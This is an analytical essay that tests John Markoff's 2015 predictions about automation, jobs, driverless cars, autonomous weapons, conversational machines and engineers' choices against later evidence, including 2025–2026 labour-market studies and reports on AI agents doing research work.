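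Markoff's main evidence was farming. He told Van Nuys that more than half of Americans had worked in agriculture at the start of the 20th century and that less than 2 per cent did now, yet more than 140 million people had jobs, more than ever before. The usual estimate for 1900 is closer to 40 per cent, which hardly weakens his point. The record number of workers is less impressive than it sounds, because employment usually rises as the population grows. Markoff admitted that the share of adults in work or looking for it was historically low, which he thought was mainly because his own generation had begun to retire.

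A member of the Seattle audience pointed out that Keynes had also predicted a 15-hour working week. "Keynes hasn't been perfect," Markoff replied. The objection was a good one, because Keynes supported Markoff's case less than Markoff supposed. In the essay containing this prediction, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he expected that people would eventually have much less work to do.

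The same man had said that machines replaced brawn until recently and were now replacing brains. Markoff's optimism rested on ageing populations, so the man asked where the replacement jobs would come from in countries whose populations were still growing. "Let me be direct, I don't have a good answer," Markoff said, and he allowed that there could be a "jobpocalypse". He then turned to Keynes and the growing economy. History supports the view that new work will appear, but a young person in a country with a growing population can't learn from it what that work will be, or whether machines will do it too.

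He was also unsure who would gain. His friend Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, blamed technology for rising inequality. Markoff told Synced that tax policy might explain it as well, and that he hadn't seen evidence that settled the question. He recommended the labour economist David Autor, who had popularised the idea that the American economy was "hollowing out" as well-paid but repetitive office jobs disappeared. Markoff said that ordinary software, which he would not call AI, had replaced many of those workers.

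Productivity growth is one way to test the predictions of mass unemployment that people were making in 2015. If machines were replacing people quickly, output per hour of work should be rising fast, because fewer people would be producing the same goods. Markoff told Van Nuys that productivity growth came and went, and that economists disagreed about whether they could still measure it properly. Neither point gave those predictions much support.

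### Retraining and basic income

Markoff wanted the government to pay for education. He told Van Nuys that it might guarantee an education to any unemployed person who needed a new skill, and compared this with the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for American veterans to go to college. In Seattle he said the country should "socialize education", because a capitalist economy needs skilled and flexible workers. He also praised Alex Vardakostas, who was building a machine to make hamburgers. Vardakostas planned to employ people to serve the food for at most two years each, and to support their schooling during that time so that they could move on to more skilled work.

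Markoff was less keen on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. His doubts were mostly political. He thought ideology would make it very difficult to introduce in America, and he preferred to support people who were willing to retrain. He told Van Nuys that trials in Indian villages had found that a basic income made people more entrepreneurial, not lazy.

Retraining works only if there are jobs to train for, so it is no answer to the man in Seattle. Even when the jobs exist, moving into them may be slow. According to Play Podcasts, Autor told Roberts in March 2016 that his research on trade with China had found large and lasting damage to manufacturing jobs and the places that depended on them. Automation could do similar harm to a town even while national employment keeps growing.

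Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range six to 16 million) may need to change occupation. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. They also thought that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. That is close to Markoff's position, but the retraining figures make his remedy look like a very large undertaking.

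### White-collar jobs in 2026

The collapse that Markoff doubted has not happened, but office work in the United States has weakened. In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

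The larger figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists the correction of that overhiring, streamlining and automation among the reasons for the decline. Markoff's 2015 explanation, retirement, doesn't fit well, because an ageing population should also make jobs outside offices harder to fill.

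Task automation could produce this pattern. If software does a fifth of the work in a department of ten, the manager can wait for two people to leave and not replace them, instead of dismissing anyone. The remaining staff keep their jobs, as Markoff expected lawyers to, but graduates have two fewer jobs to apply for.

Opinion about those graduates is as divided as it was when Markoff looked into the question. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, contrasted a Wall Street Journal report that AI was driving job losses among recent graduates with an Andreessen Horowitz article that called the AI job apocalypse "a complete fantasy". Hill thought that new research on college subjects and employment had strengthened the evidence that AI played a part, but that the correction in technology hiring still explained some of the losses.

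The number of jobs may also be the wrong measure of automation's effects. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the occupations with the most use, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 relative to the others, but there was no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost most, and top earners saw no significant change. The comparison assumes that wages in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful in years with high inflation and a slump in technology hiring. If the result is right, though, automation is holding down many workers' wages, which Markoff's question about how many jobs would survive did not cover.

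Those records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which also sorts use into two categories much like Markoff's AI and augmentation. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation when the user works through it with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In February 2025 it classified 57 per cent of conversations as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. In September 2025 it reported that 77 per cent of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software was automation, so individuals used the model more as Engelbart would have wanted than companies did.

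## Human control: his evidence from cars, weapons and digital assistants

Markoff thought the people who build machines decide whether the machines replace people or serve them. He told Bishop that "it's a designer's choice", that too many people believed the machines were designing themselves, and that a hammer with a couple of billion transistors in it is still a hammer. In the written highlights of his Fresh Air interview, he said designers were putting people into their systems or leaving them out "sometimes knowingly and sometimes unknowingly".

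Markoff talked about cars, weapons and digital assistants in enough detail to test the claim that a given designer could have built something different and stayed in business. That claim doesn't follow from the fact that people designed machines, which was beyond serious dispute in 2015.

### The sleeping driver

The hand-off problem arises when a car drives well enough that the person behind the wheel has nothing to do and, after a while, picks up a phone or dozes off. When the car meets a situation its software can't handle, it returns control to the driver, who has to look up, work out what is happening and steer. Markoff told Bishop that someone who was asleep or playing World of Warcraft would not do this in a quarter of a second. At 65 miles an hour a car travels about 95 feet per second, so it goes nearly 500 feet if the driver needs five seconds to take over.

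Better software can make the problem worse, because drivers stay alert when the car needs their help every ten minutes but stop watching when it needs help only once a month.

Google had been testing its self-driving cars with two people on board to oversee them. In early 2014, by Markoff's account, it began lending the cars to employees for their commutes and recording what they did inside. The employees were distracted, "up to and including falling asleep". Google decided it could not solve the problem and switched to a small car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake. The car had a soft foam front and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Markoff thought it might work in a city centre, since traffic in San Francisco and New York averaged 17 or 18 miles an hour.

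Markoff had once been in a failed hand-off himself. He was riding through Arizona in Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's second driverless race, with Sebastian Thrun, who ran the project and later started Google's driverless car project. Thrun had a red button for emergencies. When the sensors picked up a branch, the car swerved off the gravel road and into a bush before Thrun could press the button. Thrun was an expert and he was awake, though Markoff said the ride had started to get boring.

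Markoff preferred Toyota's approach. In September 2015 the company announced $50 million for research at Stanford and MIT on a car that a person would drive while software watched for mistakes, like a "guardian angel", as he put it to Robohub. This reverses the hand-off, so that control passes from an inattentive person to a machine that is always attentive. Markoff admitted that this was also very hard to build, but thought it more solvable.

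On Fresh Air, however, he also predicted that within about five years people would expect to supervise their cars on the freeway instead of driving them. He was right, but Google's employees had fallen asleep while supervising cars in this way. In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, steering itself, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Federal investigators blamed the crash partly on the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

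The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg reviewed Markoff's book and one by David Mindell of MIT for *Nature* in October 2015. He reported that Mindell, who also wanted people in control, thought Google's remedy of removing the steering wheel was a mistake. Mindell argued that a machine may run by itself for a time, but its makers' intentions and assumptions are always built into it.

Some of those assumptions concern whom to protect. Markoff told Bishop that designers of self-driving cars would have to work on the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to steer a runaway vehicle away from a large group of people and into a smaller one. He told PBS NewsHour that it was "kind of a false dichotomy", because cars that are never distracted and communicate with each other might avoid the situation. Even if he was right, somebody still has to decide how much room a car leaves a cyclist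 when this holds up the traffic behind.

### The driving forecasts

Bishop's four-year-old daughter would be old enough to drive in 2027, 12 years later. He asked Markoff for the chances that she would be driving or riding in a fully autonomous vehicle by then. "This is controversial but my sense is zero," Markoff said. He mentioned the many unusual situations software would have to handle, as well as regulation and legal liability. On Fresh Air he had said only that he didn't think truly self-driving cars would arrive in the next decade.

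Both forecasts were wrong. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In July 2025 it began letting 14- to 17-year-olds there ride alone, so a girl the age of Bishop's daughter could have taken one to school. Markoff had allowed for a slow car on a campus or in a retirement community, but Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. They still depend on the company having mapped the area. Someone who thinks a fully autonomous car must be able to go anywhere could therefore defend his scepticism, but would struggle to defend the forecast of zero.

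Waymo avoided the hand-off problem by never asking a passenger to take over. The car must be able to stop safely without help, and it can then request advice from remote staff. This removes the quarter-second deadline but can leave a car blocking the road. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. Mindell's point therefore holds in a weaker form, because people still help to run driverless cars.

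Markoff's forecast about jobs was much more accurate. He told Van Nuys that three million Americans drove trucks and taxis for a living, and that he did not expect a dramatic effect on them in the next decade. The Labor Department counted about 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2014 and about 2.2 million in 2024. Driverless freight had barely begun. Aurora started hauling goods between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

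Markoff had given the same reasons for both forecasts. One failed, but the other held because Waymo's fleet was still too small to have much effect on national employment. It had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. If each did the work of three drivers on successive shifts, the fleet replaced 7,500 people, or 0.25 per cent of Markoff's three million. A fleet ten times as large would replace 2.5 per cent. A technology can work for years before it noticeably affects national employment, and by then the forecast's ten years may be over.

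### A missile's last 300 miles

Markoff's example of a weapon moving beyond human control was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States was developing for the Pacific. He told Van Nuys that it would fly perhaps 500 or 600 miles, the last 300 without contact with people or networks. The military called it "semi-autonomous" because a person picked the target, but the missile's own software would identify that ship when it reached the enemy fleet. Markoff called this "a slippery slope". He expected the missile to enter service in 2018, and it did.

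The missile needs software to find its target because the target moves. A missile flying slightly below the speed of sound takes about half an hour to cover 300 miles, and in that time a fast warship can travel some 17 miles. The person therefore chooses a description of a ship, and the software decides which ship fits it. If a ferry has sailed into the area, its crew's safety depends on whether the software identifies it correctly. This is a slippery slope because each further step looks small. For example, a commander who trusts the software to find one named ship may next let it choose among ships of the same class.

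Markoff told Van Nuys that America had no purely autonomous weapons. In the same answer he called a landmine an autonomous weapon, "just a really stupid" one. The United States still had a stockpile of anti-personnel mines, so by his own definition it already had autonomous weapons, and these couldn't distinguish a soldier from a child. His objection to the new weapons must therefore be about what their better ability to choose targets makes possible.

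He was most worried about dictators. Small dictatorships could put face recognition on aircraft to look for people on the ground, he said, which would make it easier to control a population. He was "virtually certain" that this would happen. He didn't explain why control would be easier, but another of his comments to Van Nuys suggests a reason. A single Predator drone mission, he said, could involve 150 to 170 people, including intelligence analysts, pilots and lawyers. Any of them might object or talk to a reporter, so a ruler whose weapons need only a handful of operators has far fewer people to keep loyal.

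At a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The drafters will have to decide whether choosing a target half an hour before the strike, as with the missile Markoff described, counts as human control.

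### Twenty million users and a soup of algorithms

Markoff found conversation with machines one of the most intriguing subjects he had covered, partly because he could see progress. His main example was Xiaoice, the Microsoft chatbot whose users often typed "I love you". He told Bishop that 10 million of its 20 million users had several conversations with it every day, and that half of all users had thanked it. Many wrote to it late at night. Microsoft had collected questions and answers from across the Chinese social web, so the program could usually find a reply that a real person had given to a similar remark.

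The figures can overstate users' attachment, because someone who types "I love you" once to see what happens counts the same as someone who means it. The repeated daily conversations are better evidence of attachment. The figures also don't show whether the attachment did any harm. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, worried that people would replace friends with machines, but a Chinese programmer at IBM told Markoff that Xiaoice gave people in a crowded society somewhere to be alone with their thoughts.

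Markoff was less troubled than Turkle. His mother had taught children with special needs, and she despaired because many of them had heard too little language at home before they reached her at six or seven. If a cheap robot could talk to such a child when the family didn't, he asked Van Nuys, "why not?" He was warier of Jibo, a talking robot for the home, because he didn't see how its makers could promise that nobody would be listening.

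Alan Kay, who designed the first modern personal computer, gave Markoff a way to think about these relationships by pointing him to a passage about a master and a slave in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The master wants another person to recognise him, but recognition from someone he treats as a thing is worth little to him. He also comes to depend on the slave, who does the work and learns from it. Kay argued that people could design machines as slaves, masters or, ideally, partners. Markoff thought Siri was a good example of a partner.

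The blog Afflictor objected that the comparison with slavery was hyperbolic as long as machines weren't conscious. But Markoff was worried about the effect on the machine's owner. A child who spends all day giving orders to something with a human voice may pick up the habit whether or not the machine can suffer.

Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, also warned about dependence. He wrote that the Romans let their Greek slaves think for them and soon could not think independently. This history is doubtful, since Cicero relied heavily on his slave and secretary Tiro and could still think for himself. Markoff's modern example, that following GPS directions weakens spatial memory, has some support. In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more. They retested only 13 of them three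 years later, but the heavier users' spatial memory had declined more steeply.

Markoff later put this more strongly. He told Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic*, in an article that Nextgov also published as *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016), that people between 20 and 35 were surrounded by "a soup of algorithms" telling them where to get Korean barbecue and whom to date. He called this a subtle shift of control and "sort of soft fascism in a way", and asked why anyone should trust the algorithms to work in their users' interest.

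"Fascism" is the wrong word for advice that people are free to ignore. But the question about interests is a good one, because keeping a human in the loop gives that person little control if somebody else has picked the options. This complicates Markoff's contrast between replacing people and augmenting them. A dating service, for example, counts as augmentation because it leaves the decision to its user, but it also chooses which 20 people that user will see, and the company may earn more if none of them is a good match.

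### Competition and the designer's choice

Critics doubted that designers had as much freedom as Markoff supposed. Afflictor's reviewer enjoyed the book but thought that with companies and countries competing for so much, "such questions often answer themselves", since if one state gained a large military or economic advantage from AI, others would try to copy it. *Publishers Weekly* wrote that Markoff's hopeful emphasis on engineers' decisions "can seem muddled and evasive", because so many of the advances he described were clearly meant to eliminate labour.

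In a review of *Power and Progress*, another book that stresses choice, Daniel Sarewitz (2024) called it a truism that a particular arrangement of technology was not inevitable. It doesn't follow that any particular alternative was plausible, or that people can choose a particular future from where they are now.

Some of Markoff's remarks support the critics. He told PBS NewsHour that there would be no reason to keep the human in a purely capitalist system where cost was the only question. In Seattle he said the economics of Amazon's supply chain would "ultimately push people out of the process". In an October 2016 Times passage reproduced by Afflictor, he and Matthew Rosenberg reported that the American military was no longer debating whether to build autonomous weapons, only "how much independence to give them". Defence officials justified the weapons by pointing to China and Russia.

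Competition doesn't always favour replacing people, though, and designers have the most freedom to keep people in a system when doing so is also profitable. Markoff gave Robohub the example of Toyota, which had once pushed towards fully automated assembly lines but was now putting workers back. An automated line may be very reliable, but it doesn't improve, whereas skilled workers notice what could be done better. Toyota kept people because it expected to make better cars that way.

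Markoff told Zicari that Google, IBM and Microsoft had all publicly committed to the safe use of AI. He told Robohub that he was hopeful because young scientists and engineers around Stanford and Berkeley were thinking about these issues, and that "their values become really important". Speaking to Whitman College, he criticised the attitude in Silicon Valley that "we're just cogs in a wheel". But Paula Novash, reviewing the book for the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, described a robot engineer who told Markoff "You can't think about that" when he asked about automation's effect on people. Novash concluded that both developers and society as a whole should be thinking about it.

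In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Engineers' values had changed what a very large company built, but they had much less influence over whether the system would exist, because the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

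In his 2015 essay, Markoff recalled an older version of this problem. The economist Thorstein Veblen had expected political power to pass to engineers because they understood industrial technology. "It certainly didn't work out that way," Markoff wrote, though he wondered whether Veblen was merely premature. A simpler explanation is that engineers didn't gain this power because most of them work for somebody else.

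He may have had doubts of his own by 2020, when he gave a Stanford seminar called "Second Thoughts on Digital Utopianism". Stanford HAI's notice, *HAI Weekly Seminar with John Markoff* (2020), gives his biography but not his argument, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about designers.

### Machines that design machines

Markoff also told Bishop that machines were "not going to design themselves in our lifetime". Eleven years later, machines do some of that design work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code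 that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind has given a more mixed account. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

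Markoff's forecast is already wrong if machines "designing themselves" includes doing a large share of the research. It still holds if designing themselves means deciding what to build with no people involved, because staff at both companies set the goals. But his argument also depended on values entering a machine through many decisions by individual engineers, who now hand some of those decisions to software. A researcher who delegates a four-hour task and reads only the result has not seen the choices the software made along the way.
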